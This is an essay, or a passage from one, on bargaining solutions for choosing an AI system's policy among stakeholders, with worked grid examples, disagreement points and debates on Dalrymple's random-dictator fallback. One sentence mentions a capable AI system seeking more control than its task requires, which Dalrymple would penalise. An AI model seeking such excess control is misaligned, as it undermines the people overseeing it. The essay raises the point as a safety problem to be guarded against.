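Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, showed that a few such properties leave only one rule. Economists now usually state them as four axioms, as Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, does:

| Axiom | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Pareto optimality | No feasible point is better for someone and worse for nobody | If y ≥ F(S, d) and y ≠ F(S, d), then y is not in S |
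| Symmetry | If swapping the parties leaves the problem unchanged, they get the same | If S and d are unchanged by the swap, F₁(S, d) = F₂(S, d) |
| Scale invariance | A new unit or zero for one party's utility doesn't change the outcome | F(λ(S), λ(d)) = λ(F(S, d)), where λᵢ(x) = aᵢx + bᵢ and aᵢ > 0 |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | Deleting options that the rule did not choose doesn't change its choice | If T ⊆ S and F(S, d) is in T, then F(T, d) = F(S, d) |

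Nash built scale invariance into the utilities instead of listing it as a separate axiom. He defended the independence axiom by imagining two people who agree that a bargain is fair when they have many options. He argued that they should also be willing to promise in advance not to pursue some of the other options, and that this promise shouldn't change which bargain they think is fair.

The grid shows why only the product of gains satisfies all four. Scale invariance lets us measure each side's gain in units of what it gets from B. B becomes (1, 1), A becomes (1.25, 0.33) and C becomes (0.375, 1.5). The coordinates sum to 2 at B, about 1.58 at A and about 1.88 at C, so the whole feasible set lies on or below the line u₁ + u₂ = 2.

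The same thing happens in any problem once the point with the largest product is at (1, 1). Suppose some feasible point (1 + a, 1 + b) lay above the line, so a + b > 0. A lottery that gave this point with a small probability ε and (1, 1) otherwise would have the product (1 + εa)(1 + εb) = 1 + ε(a + b) + ε²ab. For small enough ε this is more than 1, so (1, 1) would not have the largest product.

We next draw a large square around the feasible set, with one side along the line and the two halves mirroring each other across the diagonal. If every point in the square were available, symmetry would require equal utilities and Pareto optimality would require a point on the line. Only (1, 1) meets both conditions. It is still available when we remove the points the parties can't reach, so by independence it remains the answer. Converting back to the original units gives (80, 60).

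Pareto optimality contributes little to the derivation of the Nash rule. Alvin Roth proved in 1977 that Nash's other axioms still lead to the rule if one replaces Pareto optimality with the requirement that everybody gain something, as *Efficiency-free characterizations of the Kalai-Smorodinsky bargaining solution* (2014) recounts. If one requires only that nobody lose, the axioms also allow one other rule, which is never to agree.

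Symmetry rules out much more. Without it, the remaining axioms allow unequal bargaining weights. They also allow a rule that picks A by letting the operator take its favourite policy and leaving the residents to choose among any ties. Nash interpreted symmetry as equal bargaining skill because he was predicting what two rational people would do. A solver that prescribes an outcome needs a different justification, since the residents' bargaining skill has no bearing on how long their lights should stay on. The usual justification is that a rule should treat people alike unless somebody can name a relevant difference.

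### Three other rules

*Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem* (Kalai and Smorodinsky, 1975) keeps the first three axioms and replaces the fourth. Its rule gives each party the same fraction of the most that party could gain without pushing another below its fallback. In the grid, those maximums are 100 for the operator and 90 for the residents. A lottery that picks C with probability q and B otherwise is worth 80 − 50q to the operator and 60 + 30q to the residents. Setting (80 − 50q)/100 equal to (60 + 30q)/90 gives q = 0.16. The solution is therefore 84 per cent B and 16 per cent C, worth 72 to the operator and 64.8 to the residents, which is 72 per cent of each party's maximum.

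The egalitarian rule makes the gains themselves equal. Here 80 − 50q = 60 + 30q, so q is a quarter and both sides get 67.5. The utilitarian rule picks the policy with the highest total utility. The totals are 120 for A, 140 for B and 120 for C, so it picks B.

The four rules respond differently when the problem changes. In the table below, the second column shows the results when we triple every number on the residents' scale and then convert back to the original units. The third shows the results when we remove policy A, and the fourth when we raise C's value to the operator from 30 to 50.

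| Rule | Original grid | Residents' scale tripled | Without A | C worth 50 to operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | (80, 60) | (80, 60) | (80, 60) | (70, 70) |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | (72, 64.8) | (72, 64.8) | (62.6, 70.4) | (73.7, 66.3) |
| Egalitarian | (67.5, 67.5) | (94.3, 31.4) | (67.5, 67.5) | (70, 70) |
| Utilitarian | (80, 60) | (30, 90) | (80, 60) | B and C tie |

Tripling the residents' scale adds no information about their preferences, yet the sums become 160, 260 and 300, and the utilitarian rule switches to C. The egalitarian rule moves toward A instead, because the residents' gains now look so large that the two sides' gains are equal close to A. Its solution is a lottery that picks A five times in seven. On their original scale, the residents would therefore get 90 under the utilitarian rule and 31 under the egalitarian rule. Anyone using either rule has to justify treating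 a point on the operator's scale as worth the same as a point on the residents'.

Money can supply that reason. Nash considered bargainers who value money roughly in proportion to its amount and can pay each other. They should pick the option with the largest total and split the profit equally. If the grid's numbers were thousands of pounds, the parties would choose B and the operator would pay the residents £10,000, leaving each with £70,000. The Kalai-Smorodinsky and egalitarian rules give the same answer. The utilitarian rule also picks B but doesn't determine who pays whom.

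### Should unused options matter?

The last column of the table shows the main objection to the Nash solution. Suppose C rises from 30 to 50 for the operator because engineers find a cheaper way to hold reserves. No policy has become worse for anyone, but the Nash solution moves to (70, 70), so the operator loses 10. An operator who expected this would have a reason to hide the invention.

Kalai and Smorodinsky excluded such cases with an axiom called individual monotonicity, which requires that a party not lose when the feasible set grows while the other parties' best possible gains stay the same. Under their rule, the cheaper reserves raise the operator from 72 to 73.7 and the residents from 64.8 to 66.3.

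The proof that no other rule works starts by rescaling the problem so that each side's best gain is 1, which puts their solution in the original grid at (0.72, 0.72). The next step uses a smaller problem that contains only that point, the fallback, (1, 0), (0, 1) and the lotteries among them. This problem is symmetric, so its answer must be (0.72, 0.72). Expanding it to the full problem leaves both best gains at 1, so neither side may end up below 0.72, and no other feasible point meets that condition.

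*Weak independence of irrelevant alternatives* (2025) describes a further weakness of the independence axiom, in that it holds the choice fixed even when deleting options greatly changes the balance of power. If a regulator bans A, B becomes the operator's best remaining option. At B the operator would give up nothing, while the residents would get only two thirds of their best. On this view the residents now have a fair claim to more, and the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule moves them from 64.8 to 70.4.

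A defender of Nash can answer that the operator then loses more than nine points because of a ban on something it was never going to get. This matters in practice for an AI system, because somebody has to decide which policies to train and include as options. Suppose the operator's engineers added a policy worth 150 to the operator and nothing to the residents. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution would move to about (88, 53), whereas the Nash solution would stay at B. An extreme proposal therefore helps the operator under Kalai-Smorodinsky and has no effect under Nash. I don't think either axiom is better in every case, since monotonicity is more useful when people are inventing new options and independence is more useful when they are adding options only to shift the result.

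The egalitarian rule satisfies a stronger version of monotonicity, under which adding options never makes any party worse off, whatever happens to the others' best gains. But it needs a common unit, and it can be wasteful. If C were unavailable, the residents could get at most 60, so equal gains would mean (60, 60). The operator would then get 20 points less than under B, with no benefit to the residents.

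The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule has the same defect once a third party joins. Suppose a hospital with its own generators rates A, B and C all at 100. Requiring equal fractions would hold the hospital to 72, even though giving it 100 would make no one else worse off. The obvious fix is to hand out these unused gains afterwards, which gives up exact equality but makes no one worse off.

Both scale-invariant rules also favour the bolder party. In the pie example, the Nash solution left the cautious party a third of the pie, and Garrido-Merchán calculates that the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution leaves it about 38 per cent. Kıbrıs reports a general result from 1981 that, under either rule, a party does better when its opponent becomes more cautious. This describes haggling fairly well, but it is hard to defend as a principle for dividing blackouts, because the cautious households may be the ones with the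 most to lose.

### The case for adding utilities

Harsanyi's theorem supports the utilitarian rule. It shows that a consistent decision-maker who respects unanimous preferences must rank options by a weighted sum of utilities, though it doesn't supply the weights. In *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, Peitler and Schlag (2024) use the same notion of consistency against bargaining rules, proving that no consistent arbitrator can always agree with the Nash rule, or always with the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule.

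Their rationality condition concerns how the arbitrator ranks options and lotteries over them. The ranking must obey the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms:

- The arbitrator can compare any two lotteries.
- Its comparisons never run in a circle.
- Its preferences do not jump when probabilities change very slightly.
- If it prefers x to y, it also prefers a lottery between x and some third option z to the same lottery with y in place of x. This is the independence axiom of utility theory, which is different from Nash's.

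The arbitrator agrees with a bargaining rule if the outcomes that the rule selects are exactly the ones at the top of its ranking.

The proof uses two policies, one worth (1, 0) and the other (0, 1), with a fallback of (0, 0). Both bargaining rules select a coin toss between the policies, worth (0.5, 0.5), over either policy alone. An arbitrator who agrees with either rule must therefore strictly prefer the toss to each policy. The toss differs from the first policy only in that it delivers the second policy half the time, so by independence an arbitrator who prefers the toss to the first policy must prefer the second policy to the first. By the same reasoning, an arbitrator who prefers the toss to the second policy must prefer the first policy to the second, which is a contradiction. The egalitarian rule fails in the same way.

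Defenders of the toss deny that fairness between people has to obey an axiom designed for one person's choices. In a 1989 example from the economist Mark Machina, a mother has one treat and two children. She would rather toss a coin than give the treat to either child outright, and few people would call her irrational. If the losing child asks for another toss, she can reply that the child has already had a fair chance.

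That reply is sound, but a solver would not apply it unless programmed to. If engineers ran the solver again after the draw, with the same utilities and fallback, it would recommend a new draw. So the objection from Peitler and Schlag shows that a system using lotteries must keep a record of past draws and treat them as settled, not that lotteries are unfair.

One proposed alternative is to add the utilities after rescaling them so that each party's fallback counts as 0 and its best acceptable option as 1. In the grid the totals are 1.22 for A, 1.47 for B and 1.30 for C, so B wins, and tripling the residents' scale would make no difference. The rule does worse on monotonicity than the Nash solution, however. If the operator's costs fall so that C becomes worth 50 to it, C's total rises to 1.50, the rule switches to C outright, and the operator's utility falls from 80 to 50.

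### Voting instead

A majority vote can miss how much each voter stands to gain or lose. The operator and the residents tie on every pair of policies if each side has one vote, and if each person has one, the residents outvote the company and get C, however high its cost. Peitler and Schlag borrow an example from the economist David Pearce in which five children choose between two options. Under the first, four of them get 1,001 toys and the fifth dies. Under the second, the four get 1,000 toys and the fifth is cured, but the first option wins by four votes to one.

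Today's AI systems already use rules like this. The standard way to train a language model on human feedback fits a single score to people's choices between pairs of answers. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) shows that, with enough data and a flexible enough model, this score ranks answers as the Borda count does. Many developers first reduce the choices to the majority's preferred answer in each pair. The score then follows the Copeland rule instead, which ranks answers by how many of these contests they win, regardless of margin.

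Halpern and colleagues also stress that the Borda count is sensitive to near-copies, as the grid shows. With three policies, a first place earns two points and a second place one, so A, B and C tie at two points each. If we add a slightly worse copy of A that both parties rank just below the original, first, second and third places earn three, two and one points. A then wins with four points, while B and C get three each and the copy gets two. Adding the copy would not change the Nash or Kalai-Smorodinsky solution.

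Majorities can also be unstable. Garrido-Merchán describes three parties dividing one unit of value that any two of them can seize. A division is stable only if every pair already holds at least the whole unit. The three pairs' shares would then add up to at least three units. That sum counts each party twice, so the parties would need at least one and a half units between them, and there is only one. If three towns divided spare power this way, two of them could always do better by joining against the third, whatever the three had agreed. A bargaining rule avoids this by requiring everyone's consent, which gives each party the power to force the fallback. Stakeholders still vote later in the architecture, on whether to approve the policy that the solver has chosen.

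### When to draw lots

Nash accepted that a fair bargain might consist of drawing lots to decide who gains. The utilitarian rule never requires a lottery, because some single policy always has the largest sum of utilities. The other rules often require one, and whether it is acceptable depends on what happens to the loser.

The Kalai-Smorodinsky lottery in the grid example is fairly mild. The operator has a 16 per cent chance of ending up with C, but C is worth 30 to it and the fallback is worth nothing. The lottery between A and C that replaces B when the neighbours refuse to supply power is harsher. If the fallback were worth 50 to each side, both would still gain on average, since the lottery is worth 60 to each. But the draw would leave one side with only 20 or 30, and that side would regret signing. Lotteries like that are safe only if the loser can't back out or the draw is repeated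 often.

The losing side must also trust that the draw was fair. davidad's 2022 post doesn't explain why the randomness should come from a verifiable source such as drand, but the likely reason is that a secret draw is easy to rig. Suppose an ally of the residents runs the 84–16 lottery in private and redraws whenever B comes up, stopping after five attempts. The chance of C rises from 16 per cent to 58 per cent, and nobody could tell from the single published result that the draw was rigged.

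If the parties use a public source of random numbers such as drand, they can agree in advance which future number will decide and which values select C. Several organisations jointly produce drand's numbers at fixed times, so no single organisation can choose the result, and anyone can check afterwards that the AI system is running the right policy. Agreeing on the draw in advance also leaves no room for a second one.

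### What negotiators do on their own

One argument for the Nash rule is that sensible parties would reach its solution anyway. Garrido-Merchán sets out the standard model, in which two people take turns proposing how to split a pie and each refusal multiplies its value by δ, a number below 1. A responder who refuses becomes the next proposer, so the current proposer must offer δs, where s is a proposer's share. The proposer keeps the rest, so s = 1 − δs, which gives s = 1/(1 + δ). The first proposer takes two thirds when δ is 0.5 and 50.25 per cent when δ is 0.99. As the parties become more patient, δ approaches 1 and the split approaches the Nash solution.

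Kıbrıs describes a model by Eric van Damme in which each party names a bargaining rule. If the rules' outcomes conflict, neither party may then get more than its own rule awarded it, and both rules are applied again to the outcomes that remain. Suppose that in the grid the operator names Nash and the residents name Kalai-Smorodinsky. Nash gives B every time, while Kalai-Smorodinsky gives (72, 64.8), then (76.6, 62.0), then (78.5, 60.9), approaching B. Van Damme proved that, for a large class of rules, naming Nash is the only equilibrium. But residents who named the egalitarian rule would still ask for 67.5 after every round, so van Damme's result won't persuade people who care about equal gains.

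Real people depart from these models. In 1979 Roth and Michael Malouf had pairs of players bargain over lottery tickets, each of which gave its holder a one per cent chance of winning that player's own prize. Players could only win or not win, so a player's utility was just their share of the tickets, however large the prize. The Nash, Kalai-Smorodinsky and egalitarian rules therefore all predict an even split.

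Players who knew only their own prizes did split the tickets about evenly. When they knew both prizes and the prizes were unequal, agreements shifted towards the player with the smaller prize, which brought the expected winnings closer together. The feasible set and the disagreement point had not changed, but people were judging the deal by money, which the model leaves out. A grid's stakeholders will probably also compare hours of blackout and pounds on the bill, and may reject a solution that looks balanced only in utilities.

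Singh, Borkotokey and Kumar (2026), in *Differentiable Normative Guidance for Nash Bargaining Solution Recovery*, point out that people also miss joint gains when they negotiate. Negotiators anchor on first offers and settle early, so their recorded outcomes fall well below the Pareto frontier, and AI models trained to imitate those records reproduce the shortfall. On CaSiNo, a set of chats in which pairs of people divide camping supplies, standard generative models achieved almost none of the possible joint gain. Singh and colleagues instead steered a model towards proposals with a higher Nash product as it generated them. It reached about 54 per cent efficiency on CaSiNo and 89 per cent on a second set of human negotiations, and every proposal gave each party at least its fallback. A bargaining solver should therefore compute the solution from the parties' utilities, because copying how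 people bargain would carry the same losses into the policy.

### Matching the rule to the case

If the parties can pay each other and money reasonably measures what is at stake, the choice of rule hardly matters, because they can choose the policy with the largest total value and share the surplus. A grid operator already bills its residents, so this approach is the first to try.

If the parties can't pay each other, the choice of rule depends next on whether their gains can be measured in a unit that everyone accepts. If such a unit exists and the stakes are basic needs, measured for example in hours without heating, the egalitarian rule protects whoever gains least. If it exists and the decisions are small and frequent, so that the same people win some and lose some, the utilitarian rule produces the largest total gain and needs no lotteries. It should still exclude any policy that leaves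 a party below its fallback, because that party would refuse to sign.

If there is no common unit, the choice is between Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky. The Nash rule is the safer default when the parties themselves propose the policies, because extreme proposals and near-copies don't change its choice. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule is better when an independent body controls the menu and the parties are expected to keep improving it, because then nobody has a reason to hide a cheaper method. In the grid, the two rules differ by eight points for the operator and about five for the residents, and a modest error in measuring the operator's costs could produce a larger difference.

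## Setting the disagreement point

In the grid, the operator loses eight points when the Nash rule is replaced by the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule, but it can lose far more when the fallback changes. The table below keeps the three policies fixed and varies only what happens if the operator and the residents fail to agree.

| If talks fail | Disagreement point | Nash | Kalai-Smorodinsky | Egalitarian |
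|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI system stays off | (0, 0) | (80, 60) | (72, 64.8) | (67.5, 67.5) |
| The operator deploys its own system | (70, 0) | (90, 40) | (89.0, 41.9) | (96.7, 26.7) |
| The law guarantees the residents a supply | (0, 45) | (52.5, 76.5) | (56.5, 74.1) | (39.4, 84.4) |
| A coin toss decides whose favourite policy runs | (65, 55) | (76.7, 62) | (75, 63) | (73.8, 63.8) |

For a given fallback, the choice of rule changes the operator's utility by at most 17 points, while under the Nash rule the choice of fallback changes it by 37.5. Only the utilitarian rule doesn't depend on the fallback. It picks B in all four cases, and B happens to leave both sides above their fallback.

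In the second row, the operator installs its own controller if talks fail. The controller runs policy A without the few protections that A gives the residents, so they are no better off than with no AI system. The operator expects 70, given the same 30 per cent risk of collapse as before. Any mix of A and B that gives the operator x gives the residents 220 − 2x. The product of the gains is (x − 70)(220 − 2x), which peaks at x = 90 with a value of 800. B alone would score 10 × 60 = 600, and so would A. The solution is a coin toss between A and B, worth 90 to the operator and 40 to the residents.

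On a straight stretch of the frontier, the Nash solution gives a party half a point for every extra point of its own fallback. At a corner, the solution can stay the same while a fallback rises. Starting from (0, 0), the operator's fallback can rise to 50 before the solution leaves B, but the residents' can rise only to 12. An engineer could therefore make a large error in the operator's fallback without changing the policy, while a smaller error in the residents' fallback could change it.

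The economist William Thomson proved in 1987 that, under the Nash, Kalai-Smorodinsky and egalitarian rules, a party never loses when its own fallback improves and nothing else changes. With two parties, the other party bears the loss, but with three, one of the others can gain too. Suppose the only choice is between a policy worth 100 each to the operator and a factory and 0 to the residents, and a policy worth 100 to the residents and 0 to the other two. If every fallback is 0, the Nash solution gives the first policy a probability of two thirds. Raising the operator's fallback to 30 raises that probability to 73 per cent, so the factory gains about six points although its own fallback is still 0.

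### Delay, breakdown and walking out

The formula needs one fallback utility for each party, but talks can fail in different ways. In 1986 the economists Ken Binmore, Ariel Rubinstein and Asher Wolinsky used a model in which two people take turns making offers to show that the right fallback depends on why the parties settle. If they settle because they want an agreement sooner, the disagreement point is what each gets while the talks continue, and the utilities should reflect how patient they are. If they settle because every refusal risks ending the talks for good, the disagreement point is what each gets after the talks end, and the utilities should reflect how they feel about risk.

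A party may also be free to leave the negotiation at any time. When arguing harms the parties only through delay, what the party would get by leaving sets the minimum it must receive in a settlement, but is not part of the disagreement point. Economists call this the outside-option principle.

Suppose the AI system stays off while the two sides argue, which is worth 0 to each, and the operator can leave at any time to install its own controller, worth 70 to it. B would give the operator 80, so it would lose by leaving. The residents have no reason to concede anything to keep it, and the solution remains B. If the operator's own controller were worth 85, it would leave if offered less than that, so the solution would be (85, 50). Using 85 as the operator's disagreement payoff would instead produce (97.5, 25). The residents would then give up 35 points to keep the operator from leaving, when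 10 would have been enough.

Binmore, Avner Shaked and John Sutton tested the principle in an experiment published in 1989. Pairs of people bargained over a sum of money, and one person in each pair could leave for a fixed payment. The principle predicted the agreements better than the usual method of treating the payment as a disagreement point. The payment affected the agreements mainly when it was worth more than its holder could expect from staying.

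In other experiments, bargainers receive their fallbacks whenever they fail to agree, so they ought to take full account of them. Anbarci and Feltovich (2013), in *How sensitive are bargaining outcomes to changes in disagreement payoffs?*, had people bargain against a series of opponents. The computer drew new, unequal fallbacks for each game, and both players knew them. When two people divide a fixed sum of money, the Nash solution gives a bargainer 50 pence more for each extra pound of their own fallback and 50 pence less for each extra pound of their opponent's. The subjects responded to both fallbacks about half as much as the theory predicted. For example, if two people divide £20 and one has a fallback of £8 while the other has nothing, the Nash solution gives them £14 and £6. A response half that size gives them £12 and £8.

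The shortfall appeared both when the players each named a demand and when they negotiated freely, and it persisted in late rounds and with moderately different stakes. Anbarci and Feltovich show that a simple model of people who care about each other's payoffs can explain it, but risk aversion can't. In a later experiment, reported in *How fully do people exploit their bargaining position?*, they made subjects earn their fallbacks, which might have made subjects readier to use them. About a quarter of the time, one player's fallback was worth more than half the total, so that player would have lost money by accepting an equal split. Subjects still under-used their position, and Anbarci and Feltovich name fairness and the pull of obvious splits as plausible reasons.

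A bargaining solver applies the formula in full, so it would reward a strong fallback more than the stakeholders would if they negotiated in person. The side with the weak fallback might well reject the result, even though it follows correctly from the numbers. This is a reason to enter strong alternatives as floors unless a breakdown would really bring them about.

### What could serve as the fallback

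davidad's 2022 post names no disagreement point. The nearest thing in it is the review at the end, where stakeholders compare the chosen policy with the status-quo trajectory. The reviewers' comparison and the solver's fallback ought to match. A solver that started from (0, 0) would offer B to an operator that could get 85 alone, and the operator would vote it down.

**The status quo.** Letting things go on as they are is the natural candidate. People know what they have now, and the fallback is believable because it requires nobody to do anything. But it carries today's inequalities into the agreement, since a party that is badly off today will accept less. The status quo can also change. Suppose the power station that supplies the residents is about to close, and that without an agreement their utility will fall to −140 while the operator's stays at 0. The Nash solution becomes (90, 40),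 the same as when the operator could deploy alone. The operator might let the station run down to get this result. Designers must therefore choose between current utilities, which will soon be out of date, and a forecast, which the parties will dispute.

**No AI.** Dalrymple's *A list of core AI safety problems* (August 2023) explains how his architecture would deal with thirteen problems. One is that a capable system may seek more control than its task requires. His remedy includes penalising the system for moving the world away from the course it would have taken if no powerful AI system had acted.

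That same course could serve as a fallback, and it would give nobody an advantage for being ahead in building AI. But it may be impossible to return to the world it describes. A company that already runs a powerful system will compare any agreement with keeping that system, whatever the official fallback is.

**Deployment by one party, or a race.** This fallback is the most realistic when one party can act alone, because that party won't accept less than it would get by doing so. But it rewards power and optimism about the risks. Dalrymple's case for a coalition, in the annex to the explainer by Kolly and Segerie, rests on rivals' fear of a race, and the grid shows how much the strength of that fear matters. If the operator puts the risk of collapse at 50 per cent, its fallback is 50 and the solution is B. At 30 per cent the solution is (90, 40), and at 10 per cent it is policy A outright,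 worth 20 to the residents. Over this range, the residents lose ten points of utility for every ten percentage points that the operator takes off its estimate.

When both sides can race, optimism about winning can rule out a bargain. Suppose a residents' cooperative could also build a controller, and whoever finishes first runs its favourite policy. If each side thinks it has a 70 per cent chance of winning, the operator expects 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 30 = 79 and the residents expect 69. No policy or lottery gives both that much. At even odds they would expect 65 and 55, and both would prefer B to racing.

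If the race could also end in a collapse worth 0 to each side, and both sides put the chance of that above about 7 per cent, some lottery between B and C is better for both than racing, even though each still expects to win. This supports Dalrymple's argument, because a fairly small fear of collapse is enough. But both sides must share that fear, since a single confident racer can still refuse the lottery.

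One way to avoid the dispute over forecasts is to calculate the result of competition. *Nash-Bargaining HalpernSGD via Limited-Memory MultiLRSGA* (Foglia, Pisani and Colao, 2026) does this to train a neural network on several objectives at once. The method divides the network's parameters among the objectives and adjusts each share to reduce the error on its own objective. It stops when changing any one share alone would barely reduce that objective's error, which is approximately a Nash equilibrium. The errors at that point become the disagreement point, and a second phase maximizes the product of the improvements on them. On a fluid-flow problem divided into three regions, the method outperformed several established optimizers.

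In the grid, the operator might control the power stations and the residents their batteries and appliances. A simulation could then find what happens if each side acts selfishly, so neither would have to trust the other's estimate. However, whoever decides what each side controls at the start also decides much of the outcome.

**A legal minimum** protects people who have no power to act alone, and a court or parliament could set it with more legitimacy than an engineer. Its effect depends on where it enters the calculation. If the residents must get at least 45 from any policy, B remains the solution, because it gives them 60. If 45 is instead what they get when talks fail, the Nash solution is (52.5, 76.5), a lottery that picks C 55 per cent of the time.

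Who pays for the emergency supply also matters. The (0, 45) in the table is for the case where taxpayers pay. If the operator had to pay, and this lowered its fallback to −30, the solution would move to (37.5, 85.5). The legislator would then have given the residents nearly everything they asked for, even if the only aim was to keep homes warm.

**An undecided fallback.** The parties may not know which fallback applies. Suppose a court is equally likely to rule that the operator may deploy alone or that the residents have a guaranteed supply. If the two sides wait for the ruling and then bargain, they will reach (90, 40) or (52.5, 76.5), which average (71.25, 58.25). If they bargain now, the disagreement point is the average of the two fallbacks, (35, 22.5), and the solution is B, which is better for both than waiting. Youngsub Chun and Thomson analysed uncertain disagreement points in 1990.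 Early settlement requires the parties to agree roughly on the odds, though, because both would wait if each were sure of winning in court.

### A random dictator

In the August 2023 list, Dalrymple kept the random-dictator fallback from his two-party code. He wanted an outcome as close as possible to a fair improvement for every citizen, and he also argued that engineers and governments need to be able to work together without hiding their goals. This fallback doesn't require forecasting a race or ruling on existing rights. Everybody has the same chance of being picked as dictator, and the disagreement point is always feasible because it comes from a lottery over policies.

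Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, also have to choose a disagreement point. They consider a person who isn't sure which moral theory is true, and they treat the theories as bargainers, giving each a bargaining weight equal to the person's confidence in it. Because the bargaining is only a metaphor, nothing real happens if talks fail. No fact therefore determines the disagreement point, and they can judge each candidate only by what it leads to. Besides the random dictator, they consider "doing nothing" and a point that gives each theory its worst available option. They find no choice uniquely compelling.

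One of their examples shows the problem with the worst-option point. A grant-maker is torn between a theory that counts the welfare of all sentient animals and one that counts only human welfare.

| Application | All animals count | Only humans count |
|---|---|---|
| Cash for poor communities | 10 | 10 |
| Leaflets promoting veganism | 20 | 0 |
| Eradicating a disease | 15 | 9 |
| Injecting rats with random chemicals | −50 | 0 |

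With equal confidence in both theories and only the first three applications, the worst-option point is (10, 0) and the Nash solution is to fund the disease project. The fourth application is worse than cash on both theories, so nobody would fund it. But adding it moves the worst-option point to (−50, 0), which makes cash the Nash solution, with a product of 600 against 585 for the disease project. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest this is a reason to look for the worst option only among the Pareto-optimal ones.

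The random dictator passes that test, because nobody's favourite is a bad option for everyone. But it can let a party gain by proposing an extreme policy. With a fallback of (0, 0), the Nash solution stayed at B when the operator's engineers added a policy worth 150 to the operator and nothing to the residents. With a random dictator, the new policy becomes the operator's favourite, so the fallback rises from (65, 55) to (90, 45), and the Nash solution moves from (76.7, 62) to about (93.8, 48.2). Nash's protection against extreme proposals holds only if the proposals can't change the fallback. The random dictator point is also undefined when a party has two equally good favourites that other parties don't value equally.

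The same paper also shows that the outcome can depend on how many decisions are bargained over at once. In its example, a person with equal confidence in two theories faces two separate decisions. The first has very high stakes under one theory and low stakes under the other, and the second has the reverse. If the person bargains over each decision alone, the solution is two coin tosses, which score 0 under each theory on the paper's scale. If the person bargains over both together, each theory's preferred option can be chosen where its stakes are high, and the result scores 9 out of a possible 10 under each. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt count this against the Nash rule, because its advice depends on how the decisions are grouped. For an AI system's policy, it is a good reason to settle the whole policy in one bargain, since separate talks on reserves and on the order of blackouts would lose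 the trade between them.

They also work out when a theory with very little weight can dictate the result. Suppose one party has 99 per cent of the bargaining weight and the other has 1 per cent, and each rates its own favourite policy at 1 and the other's at 0. If failing to agree is worth 0 to the small party but less than −99 to the large one, the Nash solution is the small party's favourite, with certainty. This is a problem for anyone who hopes that fear of a race will lead people to negotiate, because the more the others fear failing to agree, the more a small group that doesn't fear it can extract.

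### People who want others to suffer

Thomas Cederborg makes a harsher version of this objection to the random dictator. His post *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* discusses a form of coherent extrapolated volition in which people's delegates negotiate with the random dictator as their fallback. He argues that some people believe heretics deserve eternal torment, and that a powerful AI would be very good at tormenting them. He repeated the argument in the comments under Dalrymple's list.

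Suppose one person in a hundred is a fanatic who believes the other ninety-nine deserve torment. To each of the ninety-nine, a world without AI is worth 0, a world run by any of them is worth 10, and torment is worth −10,000. If the disagreement point is a lottery that picks one of the hundred as dictator, its expected value to each of them is 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 10,000 = −90.1. Any agreement worth more than that counts as a gain for them, including many that are far worse than never building the system. How bad the agreement is depends on whether the fanatic would accept something milder than torment. If he values punishment only in proportion to the harm it does them, no agreement is better than the lottery for both sides, and the ninety-nine are left with −90.1 each.

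Dalrymple replied that the dictator should choose only among policies that leave nobody worse off than they would be in a world without superintelligence. In the example, the fanatic could no longer choose torment, so the fallback would be worth at least 9.9 to each of the others. This answers the first objection, but it makes the no-AI world the foundation of the bargain and leaves the random dictator to decide only how to divide any gains over that world.

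Cederborg accepted that the proposal was now importantly different, but answered that there might be no policy that improves on the disagreement point without making someone worse off. Someone who thinks an AI that spares heretics is an abomination will prefer no AI to such an AI. If two people think this, and their different definitions of heresy together cover everybody, then any AI that improves anyone's life will leave at least one of the two worse off. Among billions of stakeholders, two such people probably exist.

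Another participant proposed changing the baseline to a world in which the AI system exists but does nothing, so that nobody could object to its existence. Cederborg answered that some fanatics would object only to an AI that acts, and that they would veto any change from the new baseline too.

A further reply was that fanatics will accept a deal if they are given enough. In one example, ten people share twenty cakes, and one of them dislikes every cake the other nine eat as much as he enjoys one of his own. The Nash solution gives him eleven cakes and each of the others one, which leaves everybody better off than if nobody had any cakes. If nobody were spiteful, it would give everyone two. So his spite halves the others' shares and gets him more than five times as many cakes, even with the safest fallback on offer.

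Cederborg would keep the fallback but change which preferences count, giving each person a say in whether the system adopts other people's preferences about them. He concedes that the idea is badly underspecified and has many borderline cases. In the grid example, residents who want the neighbouring region to keep its power also have preferences about other people, and nobody would want to exclude those. Still, the cake example suggests that changing which preferences count is the right approach, because no choice of fallback removes the reward for spite as long as spite counts as a gain or a loss like any other.

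### When someone prefers the fallback

A stakeholder can prefer the fallback to every policy on offer without being a fanatic. Suppose a village with its own small hydroelectric plant joins the talks. If nothing is agreed, it keeps the plant to itself and gets 50. It rates A at 40, B at 45 and C at 30, so no lottery among the three can give it more than 45. The standard definition of a bargaining problem excludes such cases by assuming that some feasible point is better than disagreement for everyone, so software has to check that this assumption holds.

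If a policy would leave both parties worse off than the fallback, their negative gains multiply to a positive number, so a program that only looks for the largest product could choose that policy. For example, a fallback of (110, 95) is better for both sides than every policy in the grid. The products are 750 for A, 1,050 for B and 400 for C, so the program would deploy B. Foglia and colleagues avoid this by replacing each gain with a smoothed quantity that is always positive, so training can continue even when an objective is below its fallback. This is sensible when the "parties" are error terms in a neural network, but with real stakeholders it would remove their right to refuse a policy that is worse for them than the fallback.

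The first thing to try is adding a policy that the village would accept. Engineers could write a version of B that leaves the village in charge of its own plant, which might be worth exactly 50 to the village, the same as its disagreement payoff. The village would then have no reason to object, but its gain would be zero, so the product of gains would be zero for every policy it could accept. The solver should therefore require that the village get at least 50 and maximize the product of the other parties' gains. If money can change hands, the operator could instead pay the village to accept the ordinary version of B.

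If neither works, somebody should ask how the village gets its 50. A village that built its plant has a better claim to its fallback than one that draws power from the shared line without paying. A regulator could fairly close that loophole before running the solver. If the village did build its plant, no policy makes everyone better off, and the solver should return the fallback.

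## Handling threats that worsen the fallback

The village built its plant to get electricity, and its strong position in the talks is a by-product. A party can also create a fallback solely for use in the talks, and it can gain from doing so even if the fallback would hurt that party.

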